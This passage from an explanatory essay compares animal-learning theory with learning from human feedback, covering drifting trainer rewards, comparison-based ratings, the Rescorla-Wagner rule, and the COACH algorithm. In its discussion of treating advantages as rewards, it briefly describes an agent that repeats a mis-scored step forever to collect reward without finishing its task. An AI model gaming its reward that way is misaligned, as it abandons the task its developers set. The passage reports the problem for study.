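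Ho and colleagues also tested how feedback changes as a learner improves. In one experiment, 41 people trained a dog that became perfect and stayed so for seven simulated days. On a scale from −1 to 1, rewards for correct intermediate steps fell by about 0.05 a day but were still about 0.43 at the end of that week. If people had given pure advantages, these rewards would have fallen to nearly zero. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate which actions are correct.

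This supports the earlier finding that feedback falls as the learner improves, but it isn't an independent replication. The two papers share authors, and the later one did not repeat the comparison between bad, alright and good dogs.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for a similar drift in feedback from 50 people on agents playing three games. Their plots showed that people often rated similar behaviour differently, which Ji and Chen attribute to rising expectations. The plots can't rule out ordinary inconsistency, since nobody controlled what people expected.

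Their solution is to compare ratings given within about five seconds of each other. If a rating is quality minus expectation, a trainer who expects two points more lowers both ratings by two, so the difference stays the same. Comparisons in RLHF have the same advantage. Comparisons don't solve the problem if the trainer starts to value different things, such as reaching the goal instead of exploring.

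Comparisons can still reflect expectations about good decisions. The regret model of Knox and colleagues scores behaviour by its advantages relative to the best possible policy. These advantages don't fade as the learner improves, because the standard is fixed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers use them as rewards. If the estimated advantages are exact, the best action always scores 0 and any other action scores less, so the best policy for the original task is also optimal under these rewards. But if an error gives +0.1 instead of 0 to a step that the agent can repeat forever, the agent may collect more reward by never finishing the task.

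### What a shared formula can show

A reward model and the Rescorla-Wagner rule have similar formulas because both reduce the error of a prediction in small steps. For Rescorla-Wagner, the derivation starts from half the squared error:

½ (outcome − sum of values)²

The Rescorla-Wagner learning rule is gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, ½(outcome − sum of values)². The slope of this quantity with respect to the value of any one cue present is −(outcome − sum of values), and the rule moves each value against that slope. Many physical systems could carry out the same calculation, so a similar formula is weak evidence that a brain and a neural network work in the same way.

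Animals also depart from the formula in ways that networks don't have to. In the experiments by Burke and colleagues, mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart in time. A standard gradient update does not take elapsed time into account, so waiting ten minutes between comparisons would not make a reward model learn more from each one.

Evidence about dopamine also cannot settle how a training algorithm behaves. Whether or not dopamine carries a prediction error, the gradient of the comparison loss is still the label minus the predicted probability, and a policy still learns from a checker whose marks it can predict. Developers can derive such results from the algorithm, or train with and without a particular kind of feedback and measure the difference.

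### The case for the analogy

The strongest argument for the analogy is that any learner that combines several cues into one prediction and learns from the error is likely to show blocking, whether or not brains and networks share a mechanism. Animal experiments can therefore suggest what to look for in a network. For example, Kamin's experiments on rats give developers a reason to check whether early training on length keeps a reward model from learning to use accuracy.

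The analogy has also been a good source of algorithms. Temporal-difference learning extended the Rescorla-Wagner rule to predictions at each moment, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe the temporal-difference error as the usual signal from a critic to a policy. COACH replaces this signal with human feedback.

They also borrowed techniques from animal trainers. In lure training, an animal first learns to follow an object, which the trainer then uses to guide it through a harder task. The researchers taught a robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave a large reward when it arrived. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't require animal-training techniques. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the result doesn't show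 how well COACH works for ordinary users. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues later extended COACH to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

This record may look better than it is, because people remember the borrowed ideas that worked. Even a good idea needs checking in its new setting. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed mathematically that the original COACH can settle on the wrong behaviour because it ignores discounting. If rewards lose half their value with each step of delay, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 1.5 one step later, but COACH would favour the 1.5.

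Their corrected version follows the true policy gradient whether the trainer gives rewards, advantages or simple marks for correct actions. This is useful because the experiments with virtual dogs suggest that people don't stick to any one of these. But the proof assumes that the trainer does stick to one, so it doesn't cover a person who mixes them.
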